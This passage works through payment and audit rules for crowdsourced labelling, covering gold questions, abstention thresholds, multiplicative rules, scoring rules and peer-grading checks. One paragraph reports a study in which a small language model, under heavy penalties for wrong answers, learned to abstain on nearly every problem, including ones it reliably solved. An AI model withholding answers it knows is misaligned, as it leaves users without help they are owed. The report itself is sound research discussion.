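Guessing on the foggy photographs costs her 11 cents under the multiplicative rule and less than 5 cents under the additive one. But she also earns less for honest work under the multiplicative rule. To bring her average back to 72 cents, the requester would have to raise the top pay to about 99 cents. The random guesser would then expect to earn 12 cents, still far below 40.

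Multiplying also makes pay more erratic. A worker who is 95% sure of every label should label everything, but she has a 14% chance of getting at least one of the three gold questions wrong and earning nothing. The standard deviation of her pay is 28 cents, compared with 10 cents under the additive rule. Shah (2017) writes in *Learning From People* that more gold questions reduce the variance of pay, but for this worker that holds only under the additive rule. With ten gold questions, the standard deviation falls to 5.5 cents under the additive rule but rises to 39 cents under the multiplicative rule, where her chance of earning nothing rises to 40%.

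### Small stakes in large batches

As with separate payments, the lower the audit rate, the less a worker loses on average by ignoring the threshold. Suppose the 80-cent rule applies to a batch of 100 questions, three of them gold, and a worker abstains on 99. The remaining question has several possible answers, and she thinks her favourite is 40% likely to be right. If the question isn't gold, answering it doesn't change her reward. If it is, she gets 20 cents with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, an average of 8 cents instead of the 10 she would get by abstaining. The chance that it is gold is 3%, so guessing costs her 0.06 cents on average, and she would lose the reward in fewer than one batch in fifty.

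The general formula for the change in her expected pay is

q × (average reward from the other gold questions) × (p/t − 1).

Because of the middle term, a guess costs more when the worker has a larger reward at stake. If she were certain of the other 99 answers, the reward at stake would be 40 cents instead of 10, and the same guess would cost 0.24 cents. Small losses also add up over a batch. If she guessed on all 100 questions with a confidence of 0.4 in each answer, she would expect 5.1 cents, about half of what she would get by abstaining.

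Doubling from a low start makes the stakes even smaller for a worker who knows little. One of Shah and Zhou's trials used 126 pictures of flags, of which eight were gold. The bonus started at 0.2 cents and could reach 51. For someone who abstained on everything else, a guess at 40% confidence cost about 0.0025 cents on average. The requester can raise the stakes with a higher top pay, smaller batches or more gold questions, but Shah and Zhou leave open how to choose N, G and t. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, did make fewer errors on the questions they attempted, but Shah and Zhou don't expect workers to calculate the best policy during a short trial for small sums. They think the guarantee matters over the longer run, when people have time to look for ways to exploit a rule.

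### Several levels of confidence

A worker who is 60% sure has some information that the requester loses when she abstains. Shah and Zhou therefore extend the rule to answers that come with a stated level of confidence. In their bridge task, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and workers could choose between three responses, with these multipliers for gold questions:

| Response | If right | If wrong |
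|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely sure" | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Moderately sure" | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 1 |

The best response is the one with the highest average multiplier. "Moderately sure" averages 1.4p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds 1 when p is above 0.56. "Absolutely sure" averages 1.5p, which is higher still when p is above 0.83. A worker who is 60% confident would choose "moderately sure", which averages 1.04, and the requester would get her label with a warning about its quality.

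To design such a scheme, the requester sets two thresholds for each level. The first is the confidence at which a worker would choose that level if her only alternative were to abstain, which is 2/3 for "absolutely sure". The second is the boundary with the level below, here 0.83. No rule can work unless the second threshold is higher than the first for every level except the lowest. An answer at the top level multiplies the reward by 0 if it is wrong and by 1 divided by that level's first threshold if it is right. The multipliers for each lower level then follow from two equations that make the worker indifferent at both thresholds.

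The uniqueness result still holds under a weaker no-free-lunch requirement, which is that the worker must get the minimum payment if she gave all her gold answers at the highest confidence level and all were wrong. A mistake at a lower level no longer costs her the whole bonus. For example, three wrong answers marked "moderately sure" leave her with an eighth of the starting bonus.

With enough levels, this would come close to asking for a probability. Shah and Zhou prefer a few broad categories, citing psychological findings that people judge more comfortably and consistently in coarse steps. With more levels, the requester would learn more about what workers believe, but the workers' reports would be noisier.

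### Workers who dislike risk

The requester can adapt the rule to a worker who dislikes risk by using knowledge of how the worker values money. Shah and Zhou assume the worker maximises the average of an increasing function of her pay, called a utility function. The requester applies the multiplicative rule to utility and converts the result back into money. This is again the only rule that works under the no-free-lunch requirement.

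Suppose the worker values a payment by its square root, so she needs four times the money to be twice as satisfied. With a threshold of 1/2, three gold questions and a top pay of 80 cents, the reward starts at 1.25 cents and quadruples with each right answer, to 5, 20 and 80 cents. Under the original doubling rule, she would abstain until her confidence reached 71%. A worker who doesn't mind risk would answer too readily under the quadrupling rule, whenever her confidence exceeded 25%.

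Shah and Zhou think the correction is seldom necessary on labour platforms. A task there takes a few minutes and pays tens of cents, and workers do tens or hundreds of tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle near the average. This argument is reasonable for small batches but weaker for a worker who spends a whole day on one batch and could lose all the pay for it through a single mistake.

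### Why a batch of abstentions must earn something

In the 80-cent example, a worker who abstains on every question gets 10 cents, and she gets more at higher thresholds. With three gold questions and a threshold of 0.9, she gets 58 cents, and the requester would need 22 gold questions to bring this below a tenth of the top pay.

The requester might prefer to pay the minimum to anyone who gets no gold question right, including workers who abstain throughout. Shah and Zhou call this requirement "strong no free lunch" and prove that no incentive-compatible rule can satisfy it. A worker whose confidence is below the threshold on every question should abstain on all of them, but she would then earn only the minimum. The rule must pay more than that for some set of marks, or nobody would have a reason to answer. She has some chance of earning that larger payment if she answers a suitable set of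 questions, so she guesses.

Restricting the rule to workers who are above the threshold on at least one question doesn't help when some questions aren't gold. Suppose a worker gets one question wrong, gets another right and skips the rest. By the same reasoning as in the uniqueness proof, this worker must earn the minimum on average over all possible gold sets. Some of those sets include the right answer but not the wrong one, so one right answer with abstentions on all the other gold questions must also earn the minimum. A worker who knows only one answer therefore gains nothing by giving it.

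If every question is gold, the multiplicative rule without the payment for complete abstention does work for workers whose confidence is above the threshold on at least one question. With three questions and a top pay of 80 cents, one, two or three right answers earn 20, 40 or 80 cents, provided none is wrong. A worker who is below the threshold on every question answers only her best one. If she is 40% sure of it, she expects 8 cents instead of nothing. Shah and Zhou suggest that this rule might suit tests, or forecasts whose outcomes everyone will eventually learn. The rule can't be combined with several levels of confidence, because a wrong answer would cost the same at every level and workers would always choose the level that pays most when right.

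### Hints in place of gaps

Abstentions also leave the requester with fewer labels. To study the effect, Shah and Zhou simulated workers who answered two-option questions and abstained when their confidence was below 0.75. They combined the answers by majority vote and compared the resulting labels with those they got when every worker answered every question. Abstention led to fewer wrong labels under all five distributions of confidence they tried. The gain was largest when workers were equally likely to be certain of an answer or guessing at random. The results were similar when the workers' confidence didn't perfectly match their accuracy.

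Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Millionaire*, object that a difficult task may leave too few labels to train a model on. In their scheme, an unsure worker opens a hint and then has to answer. A wrong answer to a gold question still reduces the reward to the minimum. A right answer leaves the reward unchanged if the worker didn't use a hint, and reduces it otherwise. Their payment formula is again a product, and they present it as the only one that meets their versions of incentive compatibility and no free lunch. They also find that no rule can pay the minimum to everyone whose answers to the gold questions were all either wrong or based on hints.

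They design the scheme for hints that make workers at least 75% sure. The multiplier for a right answer after a hint is then about 0.62, and they intend workers to open the hint whenever their confidence is below about 69%. A simple calculation of expected pay doesn't support the 69% threshold. A worker who is 65% sure keeps an average of 65% of her reward by answering without the hint, while even a hint that made her certain would leave her with about 62%.

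### Marking every answer that might be right

Some workers can rule out most answers to a question but can't settle on one. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, let them mark every option they think possible. Suppose one worker believes an animal is a cheetah or a leopard, and another believes it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each can give only one answer, they may say "leopard" and "jaguar", and the requester learns little. If both mark their two candidates, "cheetah" gets two votes and the others get one each.

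The requester wants each worker to mark exactly the options to which she gives some chance, however small. No payment rule can guarantee this. A worker who is certain of one option must have a reason to leave the others unmarked, so an extra mark has to reduce her pay. But some probabilities will always be too small to justify that loss. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that people don't hold very small probabilities in mind. A worker gives each option a probability that is either zero or above some known level ρ, which has to be less than one divided by the number of options.

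Their rule starts from the top pay and reduces it by the fraction ρ for every mark beyond the first on each gold question. If the correct answer to any gold question is unmarked, the worker gets the minimum. With a top pay of 80 cents, a minimum of zero and ρ = 0.2, a worker who marks two options on one gold question and one on each of the others receives 64 cents if her marks include every correct answer. Someone who marks all four options on three gold questions has nine extra marks and receives 10.7 cents.

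With a single gold question, she earns the most on average by marking exactly the options she thinks possible. Those marks guarantee that she is paid. Removing one divides the reward by 1 − ρ, but she gave that option a probability above ρ, so her chance of being paid falls below 1 − ρ and her expected pay drops. Removing several lowers it further, and adding an option she has ruled out cuts the reward by a fraction ρ without raising her chance of being paid. With several gold questions, her expected pay is a product of such terms, so the same strategy is best for each question.

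When there are only two options, marking both is equivalent to abstaining. Marking one pays the full reward with probability p, and marking both pays 1 − ρ of it for certain, so the worker marks only one when p exceeds 1 − ρ. This is Shah and Zhou's original rule with a threshold of 1 − ρ.

Under the assumption about small probabilities, Shah and colleagues prove that no other incentive-compatible rule with the same top pay gives as little to a worker who marks everything. If workers do hold small probabilities, they still behave sensibly under the rule. A worker starts with the most likely option and keeps marking down her list as long as the next option makes up more than a fraction ρ of the total probability marked, including that option. Suppose her probabilities are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, and ρ is 0.2. The second option makes up 29% of the first two together, so she marks it. The third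 makes up only 11% of the first three, so she stops at two. Her average pay is 60% of the top amount with one mark, 68% with two and 61% with three.

The requester may instead want her to mark every option whose probability exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.2. He can then use an additive rule that subtracts 0.2 points for each mark and adds 1 point if the correct answer is marked. Each mark adds its probability minus 0.2 to her expected score, so she marks only the options above 0.2. Apart from changes of scale and starting amount, this is the only rule that works with one gold question and at least three options. For larger batches, Shah and colleagues leave open which rule is best, though they suspect that a multiplicative version has advantages.

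## Theory: the audit rate needed when finding the answer takes work

When unchecked labels and abstentions earn the same, any positive audit rate sets the right threshold, but only for a worker who already knows how confident she is. Usually she has to do some work to find out, such as enlarging a photograph or comparing the towers with a reference picture, before she can tell whether the photograph is clear or foggy. If checks are rare, abstaining or answering without looking may pay better than doing this work.

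People use "don't know" to save effort. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* describes nine experiments in three household surveys. The "no opinion" option appealed most to the least educated respondents, and it discouraged some respondents from working out the opinions they had. Companies that buy training data for language models have a similar problem with annotators, and according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), these companies rely on an honor code or on cumbersome expert checks.

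### The lowest audit rate that makes work worthwhile

Let c be the cost to the worker, in points, of examining one photograph. Let S₁ be her average score on a checked photograph if she examines it and then answers or abstains, whichever is better. Let S₀ be the best average score she can get on a checked photograph without examining it. The difference, V = S₁ − S₀, is the gain in checked score that her effort brings. If every unchecked photograph earns her u, whatever she reports, examining one is worthwhile when

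qS₁ + (1 − q)u − c ≥ qS₀ + (1 − q)u.

The unchecked pay cancels, which leaves

q ≥ c/V.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75, the fine is 3 and abstentions earn nothing. Examining a photograph takes effort worth 0.05 points to the worker. Examining makes her 95% sure of her answer on 60% of the photographs and leaves her at 50% on the rest. When she is 95% sure, her label scores an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3, or 0.8 points. She abstains on the others, so her average over all checked photographs is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If she doesn't look, her best choice is to abstain and score 0, since a blind guess with a 50% chance of being right loses a point on average. V is therefore 0.48, and the requester has to check at least 0.05/0.48, or about 10%, of the photographs.

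Three gold questions among 100 photographs are far too few. Examining a photograph then raises her average pay by 0.03 × 0.48, or 0.014 points, but costs her 0.05, so she does better to abstain on all 100 without looking. The threshold is still 0.75, but she never gets to compare her confidence with it. The requester could plant 11 gold questions instead, or keep the three and multiply the reward and the fine by about 3.5, so that a right label earned 3.5 points and a wrong one lost 10.4. The second option trades frequent checks for larger stakes, with the usual limits. If V is smaller than c, even checking every photograph isn't enough.

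The gain also depends on the question. If looking makes her 95% sure on only one in five of a set of photographs, V is 0.16 and the lowest audit rate is 31%. If she can recognise such photographs at a glance, she will abstain on them without trying, even at an audit rate that keeps her working on the others.

A higher threshold has a similar effect. At a threshold of 0.9 and a fine of 9, a label she is 95% sure of scores only 0.5 on average, so V falls to 0.3 and the audit rate has to be 17%. If the threshold is above 0.95, she has no reason to look at anything.

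Language models can also end up abstaining on almost everything. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model earned 1 point for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer, with every answer checked. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 90% accuracy, two training runs ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Its accuracy when it did answer never rose above about 80%, and it learned to abstain in general instead of deciding problem by problem. It lost no points for looking harder, so it wasn't abstaining to save effort.

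### Why generous pay for abstaining needs more checks

A requester who can't impose a fine of 3 can keep the threshold at 0.75 by paying for abstentions and lowering the fine. Suppose he pays 0.5 points for every abstention and every unchecked label, and fines a wrong label 1 point. If he checks a label given with 95% confidence, it scores 0.9 on average. That is 0.4 more than an abstention, compared with 0.8 more before. Examining a photograph brings an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 points, and abstaining without looking brings 0.5. V is therefore 0.24, half what it was, and he has to check 21% of the photographs.

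In each row of the table, the threshold is 0.75, a right label earns 1 point when checked, and unchecked labels earn the same as abstentions.

| Pay for abstaining | Fine | V | Lowest audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.48 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.36 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.12 | 42% |

The pattern follows from the product q(1 + F). Answering at confidence p earns the worker q(1 + F)(p − t) more than abstaining. In this example, her confidence after looking exceeds the threshold by an average of 0.12, counting abstentions as zero. Looking is therefore worthwhile if q(1 + F) × 0.12 is at least 0.05, which without fines requires an audit rate of 42%. A requester who pays in full for unchecked labels and nothing for abstentions already needs q(1 + F) = 4 to set the threshold, so the worker also has ample reason to look.

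Only the pay for checked abstentions weakens her incentive to look. The requester can pay any amount for unchecked photographs, provided that labels and abstentions earn the same. He can also return to an audit rate of 10% without fines if, for checked photographs, he pays 4 points for a right label, 3 for an abstention and nothing for a wrong label. This is the original rule with a fine of 3, plus 3 points for every checked photograph.

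Shah and Zhou's multiplicative rule, which pays as little as possible to someone who abstains throughout, gives workers more reason to work than an additive rule, which sums separate payments. With a threshold of 0.75, a top pay of 80 cents and three gold questions among 100 photographs, examining all the photographs raises a worker's average pay from 33.8 to 52.7 cents under the multiplicative rule and from 60 to 69.6 cents under the additive one. She is therefore willing to examine the batch if she values the effort at less than 0.19 cents per photograph under the multiplicative rule, but only if she values it at less than 0.10 cents under the additive one.

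### Scoring rules that reward effort

The requester could give up on abstentions and choose a payment rule only to make V large. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper scoring rule that makes V largest when every score must lie between 0 and 1. Without such limits no rule would be best, because the requester could always increase V by multiplying the scores. For a single yes-or-no question, the best rule gives a V-shaped plot of the worker's expected score against her belief, with the lowest point at what she believed before looking.

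When the bridge is in half the photographs, that rule pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no option to abstain. In our example, looking raises her chance of being right from 50% to an average of 77%, so V is 0.27 and an audit rate of 19% is enough. Under a Brier score on the same scale, V is about 0.12 and the required rate is 41%, almost the same as for the rule that pays 0.75 for an abstention. So a requester limited to this range of pay has to check more than twice as often to get honest abstentions as well as effort.

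If the bridge is in four photographs out of five, a worker can be right 80% of the time by answering "yes" without looking. Li and colleagues' rule removes this advantage. It can pay 1 for a correct "no" and 0.25 for a correct "yes", so either answer earns 0.2 on average if the worker doesn't look. To set these amounts, the requester needs to know how common the bridge is, but not how much a worker learns by looking.

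*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) extends the analysis to people who dislike risk. In its example, an analyst thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. If he says so, a Brier-type rule pays him 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. If he reports 50%, he gets 75 for certain. If he dislikes risk enough, he reports 50%, the closest the rule allows to "I don't know". Research that only ever moved his estimate from 50% to 75% or 25% would then earn him nothing extra. For a yes-or-no outcome, Liu and Saona find that the best rule still has its kink at the prior belief, with payments that also depend on the analyst's aversion to risk.

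### Free clues and flat payments

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives a bound of the same form as q ≥ c/V for students who grade one another's essays. In the model, reading an essay properly takes effort and gives a student useful but imperfect information about its quality. A student can also notice something without effort, such as the essay's length or the number of spelling mistakes. This second clue is unrelated to quality, but every student sees the same one. A teaching assistant grades a random share of the essays. If the assistant checks a student's grade, the student's reward depends on how the two grades compare. For an unchecked grade, the student receives a flat payment, W.

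At the lowest workable audit rate, a student is indifferent between honest work and the best strategy that takes no effort. W appears on both sides and cancels, as u did above, so it can be large enough to make the job attractive without giving anyone a reason to skip the reading. Because a student's pay never depends on what other students report, honest work is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. Wright and colleagues had already used such a rule in a large class.

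Gao and colleagues consider one reward that adds a point if the student's grade for the checked essay matches the assistant's, and subtracts a point if the student's grade for a second essay matches the assistant's grade for a third. Suppose half the essays are good and half are bad, and a student who reads carefully agrees with the assistant 90% of the time. That student earns an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points per checked essay. A student who calls every essay good earns nothing on average, even if most essays are good, because both kinds of match become more common by the same amount. If the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.05 points, the assistant has to check one grade in eight to make reading worthwhile.

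*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) presents a later version of the model in which the free clue can be partly informative. This makes skipping the work more attractive. If a student could match the assistant 70% of the time by looking only at length, the free score would be 0.2, V would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the assistant would have to check one grade in four.

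Neither version includes abstention, since every student submits a grade. The argument extends to abstention if the flat payment also covers unchecked abstentions, as it does in the photograph example, because abstaining without looking is then one more strategy that takes no effort. But if W goes only to people who submit a label, it no longer cancels, and the worker again has a reason to label photographs she can't make out. The argument also assumes that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report, but in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) it does.

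Gao and colleagues also proved that the teacher could not check less often by replacing the flat payment with a reward for agreeing with other students (peer prediction), at least under the existing rules they examined. If everyone grades by the same effortless clue, everyone agrees, so a student who reads the essay loses agreement pay as well as spending effort, and the checks have to make up for both. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute three assumptions behind this result. Gao and colleagues add up pay task by task, although a tournament that pays people by rank can motivate effort for less money. They hold the reward for a checked grade fixed, although a larger reward would lower the required rate. And they assume that students who don't read all see exactly the same clue. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, workers who made no effort answered at random,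 and at a moderate level of effort several agreement rules motivated them about as well as checking 50% to 60% of the answers. But Xu and colleagues accept that shared clues that take little effort to see are a serious problem in practice. For example, people who rate a chatbot's answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds more easily than whether it is true.

### Checking a growing crowd

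At a fixed audit rate, the number of checks grows with the number of people answering. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) studies this growth in a model where workers choose how careful to be. Each further reduction in a worker's error rate takes more effort than the last. A supervisor picks workers at random, checks one answer from each, and penalizes those whose answer is wrong.

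Suppose each worker labels ten photographs and the requester wants an error rate below 5%. At that level, cutting the error rate by one percentage point takes a worker effort worth 0.002 points per photograph, or 0.02 points for all ten. If the penalty is 10 points and the supervisor checks a worker with probability q, the cut lowers her expected penalty by 0.01 × 10 × q, or 0.1q points. She makes the effort only if q is at least 20%, so the supervisor needs about 200 checks for 1,000 workers and 2,000 for 10,000. If ten workers label each photograph he checks, one expert judgment covers all ten, but the number of judgments still grows in proportion to the number of workers.

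Gold questions would spare the expert much of this work, but workers may compare their questions and identify the ones they have in common. De Alfaro and colleagues think this is especially likely among students grading homework, where a teacher would also need new gold questions for every assignment.

Their remedy is to have workers check one another in a hierarchy. The supervisor checks one answer from each worker at the top level. Each of those workers shares one photograph with each of several workers at the next level, and so on down. Nobody knows which photographs are shared, and a worker pays the penalty if her label differs from that of the worker above her. With ten photographs per worker and four levels, the hierarchy holds 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 workers, and the supervisor makes ten checks. If he instead checked one answer from each of a random 20% of the workers, he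 would make about 2,200 checks.

The incentive doesn't weaken at lower levels, because it needs only a reasonably accurate worker at the level above. If that worker is wrong less than 5% of the time, comparing labels with hers is at least 90% as effective as comparing them with the truth. In the example, every worker is certain to be compared with the one above, so a penalty of 2 points would be enough if the worker above never made mistakes. Dividing by 0.9 gives about 2.2 points, which is enough at every level. The top level is careful because of the supervisor, the second because of the top level, and so on. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that careful work is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change.

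This works only if workers know their own level. Otherwise, they might all give the same answer to every photograph. Each would then have less than one chance in a thousand of being checked by the supervisor, and would almost certainly agree with whoever else checked her. The guarantee is also weaker than Gao and colleagues' dominant strategy, because a worker who believes the person above her is careless has little reason to take care.

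Abstention would cause a further problem, which de Alfaro and colleagues don't consider because all their workers give answers. If the worker above abstains on a shared photograph, there is no answer to compare with that of the worker below. Honest workers will tend to abstain on the same foggy photographs, so comparisons would be missing most often where guesses are most likely to be wrong.

### Gold questions for only a few workers

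*Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) also keeps the amount of checking constant, but doesn't tell workers where they stand. The requester gives gold questions to only a few workers and uses the results to estimate how accurate those workers are. Their answers to other questions then serve as an imperfect answer key for the next group, whose answers serve as the key for the group after that.

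The requester can allow for the imperfections because he has estimated them. Suppose the bridge is in half the photographs and a worker from the first group is right 90% of the time. A new worker who is right with probability x agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

If the two agree on 74% of the photographs they share, x is 0.8. The requester adds the new worker's estimated accuracy on photographs with the bridge to their estimated accuracy on those without it, subtracts 1, and pays in proportion to the result. A worker who is 80% accurate on both kinds gets 0.6 times the scale of pay. A worker who always answers "yes" gets nothing, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

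A worker will try only if the scale of pay exceeds the cost of effort for her batch divided by the result she would get by working honestly. This minimum doesn't depend on the share of workers who receive gold questions, so the requester doesn't have to raise pay as the crowd grows. In one simulation, Goel and Faltings gave 30 gold questions to five workers and used the chain of comparisons to pay groups of 25, 125 and 625 other workers. Honest workers earned more on average than those who answered without looking or systematically swapped their answers. In a preliminary trial on Mechanical Turk, workers spent longer on difficult language questions under the scheme and answered more of them correctly.

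Goel and Faltings prove that honest work is the best policy whatever other workers do, if each worker shares many questions with her comparison partner and treats all her questions the same way. They also assume that two workers' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. The free clues in Gao and colleagues' model would violate that assumption. Suppose two workers label photographs by the same clue, which is right 70% of the time. They agree on every photograph, so a requester who knows that the first worker is 70% accurate solves 0.3 + 0.4x = 1 and estimates the second worker's accuracy at 175%. Even if he capped the estimate at 100%, the second worker would earn more than an honest worker who was right 90% of the time.

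This scheme, too, covers only honest labels. Counting abstentions as wrong answers would discourage workers from abstaining. Take a worker who is certain of 60 photographs in 100 and 60% sure of the other 40, with the same mix whether or not the bridge is there. If she guesses on those 40, her accuracy is 84% and she gets 0.68 times the scale of pay. If she abstains on them, she is right on only 60% of the batch and gets 0.2 times the scale. Leaving abstentions out of the calculation would encourage them too much, since she could then earn the maximum by labeling only the photographs she was certain of, however low the requester's threshold.

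## Theory: what happens when the chance of a check depends on the report

A requester who can check only a few labels will want to check those where a mistake would do the most harm, such as labels the worker says she is certain of or labels that look suspicious. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes peer-grading software that normally picks students' work for regrading uniformly at random, but lets an instructor target high grades instead. Developers who train language models on partly checked answers also choose between targeted and random audits. However, a worker who knows how the requester targets his checks can change her reports to attract or avoid them.

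### Stated confidence under uneven checking

Suppose the requester asks the worker how likely each label is to be right and scores her answers with the Brier score, which penalizes squared error. He plans to use the most confident labels without further review, so he checks half of those with a stated probability of 0.9 or more and a tenth of the rest. Unchecked labels score zero. The table shows the worker's expected score when the score is a penalty and when she instead earns 1 minus the penalty for each checked label.

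| Her confidence | What she states | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.476 |
| 95% | 0.89 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.084 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.085 | 0.415 |

With penalties, a worker who is 95% sure does better by reporting 89%. Her expected penalty if the label is checked rises slightly, from 0.048 to 0.051, but her chance of being checked falls from 50% to 10%. She gains by understating her confidence unless she is more than about 99.7% sure, so the requester receives hardly any labels in his top category.

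With rewards, workers overstate their confidence instead. A worker who is 80% sure states 0.9 because only checked labels earn anything. Even a worker who is guessing between "yes" and "no" would earn 0.295 by stating 0.9 and only 0.075 by truthfully stating 0.5. The requester then receives every label with a stated probability of at least 0.9.

If the requester checked every label, the two versions would create the same incentives, because they differ only by a constant. Researchers use both: *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a score as a penalty, while Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, treat it as a payment. When the requester checks some reports more often than others, the constant matters because the worker receives it only if her label is checked. She seeks checks if she expects a checked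 label to earn more than an unchecked one, and avoids them if she expects it to earn less. No single payment for unchecked labels would make every worker indifferent to being checked, since an honest worker's expected reward for a checked label rises from 0.75 when she is guessing to 1 when she is certain.

### Dividing each score by its audit rate

The requester can restore the incentive to report honestly by dividing each checked score by the probability that he would check a report of that kind. In the example, he doubles the scores of labels with a stated probability of 0.9 or more and multiplies the others by ten. The audit rate then cancels out of the labeler's average score, as it did when every label had the same rate. A labeler who is 95% sure expects a penalty of 0.048 if she states 0.95 and 0.051 if she states 0.89.

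The drawback, again, is that pay varies more. For a worker who is 80% sure and says so, the standard deviation of the penalty is 0.24 when the requester checks every label and 0.90 when he checks a tenth of them and multiplies the penalty by ten. She then loses 6.4 points instead of 0.64 when he checks a wrong label. If he scales up rewards instead, the standard deviation rises to 2.6, because a right label earns 9.6 points if he checks it and nothing otherwise. It is therefore better to scale up penalties and add a fixed payment for every label.

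Chen and colleagues developed this correction for companies that ask experts to help them choose between options. Suppose a company wants to know how likely a solar project and a wind project are to make a profit. It invests in the one that looks better and pays the expert for improving on an earlier forecast of that project, but it never learns how the other would have done. The earlier forecast gave solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 1/3. If he reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he didn't improve on the wind forecast. If he reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, and he expects to earn 2/9 of a point for his better solar forecast.

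Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that dividing the score by the probability of the chosen option makes it optimal to report each forecast honestly. No payment rule can guarantee this unless the company gives every option some chance of being chosen, and the company's worst possible loss grows without limit as any of those chances approaches zero. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists alternatives, including scoring the expert against a substitute outcome that doesn't depend on the company's choice.

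A requester who asks only for "yes", "no" or "I'm not sure" can make the correction by adjusting the fine. Suppose he pays 1 point for each label unless a check finds it wrong, in which case he fines the worker 39 points. He checks 10% of "yes" labels but only 2% of "no" labels. If the worker thinks a photograph is 80% likely to show the bridge, "yes" earns her 0.2 points on average and "no" earns 0.36, so she answers "no" even though she believes it is wrong. Raising the fine for a wrong "no" to 199 points makes q(1 + F) equal to 4 for both answers, where q is the chance of a check and F is the fine. This restores the threshold of 0.75 for how confident she must be to give an answer rather than say "I'm not sure".

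The requester needs no correction if unchecked labels earn the same as abstentions, because the audit rate then has no effect on the threshold. If the threshold is at least one half, the labeler's confidence can exceed it for at most one answer. The requester can therefore check "yes" and "no" at different rates without giving her a reason to lie, although she has less at stake when she gives the answer he checks less often.

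### When uneven checks save work

Checking some reports more often than others can also strengthen incentives. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, by Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, considers students who each grade an assignment as good or bad. A student earns a reward if the teaching assistant checks her grade and agrees with it, and nothing otherwise. The paper finds the audit rates that require the least work from the assistant while making honest work each student's best policy, whatever other students do.

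In one example, 80% of assignments are good, and anyone who reads one judges it correctly 90% of the time. Three students grade each assignment, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading. If the assistant checks "good" and "bad" grades at the same rate, they have to grade half of the assignments. Under the best rule, the assistant checks about 10% of "good" grades and 29% of "bad" ones, and has to grade 18% of the assignments.

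The rarer grade is checked at a higher rate because, under a uniform rate, a student who doesn't read earns more by always writing the common grade. Suppose the reward is 1 point and the effort of reading is equivalent to 0.04 points. A student who always writes "good" agrees with the assistant 74% of the time, so at a uniform rate of 50% she earns 0.37 points. Always writing "bad" would earn her only 0.13. A uniform rate has to be high enough for honest work to earn as much as always writing "good". Checking "good" less often reduces what that shortcut earns. At rates of 10% for "good" and 29% for "bad", each shortcut earns about 0.075 points, and so does honest work after subtracting the effort.

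The saving disappears if the two grades are equally common, and it shrinks as more students grade each assignment. With ten students instead of three, the assistant grades 23% of the assignments. The rule also requires the assistant to leave some students' grades unchecked even after he has graded the same assignment. If one student writes "bad" and two write "good", he grades the assignment 29% of the time, but checks the "good" grades against his own only about a third of those times. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that checking all three students whenever he grades an assignment would increase his total work.

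The rule works only when there are two grades and the teacher knows how common each one is. If only half the assignments were good, a student who wrote "bad" every time without reading would earn 0.145 points at the same rates, while an honest student would earn 0.120 after subtracting her effort.

The rule also depends on unchecked grades earning nothing. Suppose a student earns the full reward for an unchecked grade and loses it only if the assistant checks and disagrees. She then wants to avoid checks, so writing "good" without reading beats honest work at the rates above. The two rates have to be reversed, so the assistant must check 29% of "good" grades and 10% of "bad" ones. An instructor who targets high grades, as *Mechanical TA 2* allows, therefore strengthens students' incentives to read if unchecked grades earn full credit, but can weaken them if only checked grades count.

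### Audits of false claims

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) models an agency that gives a benefit to every applicant whose score is above a cutoff. The score depends partly on what applicants say about themselves. The agency can audit only a limited number of them, so it has to decide whom to check. Applicants it catches lying lose the benefit and pay a fine.

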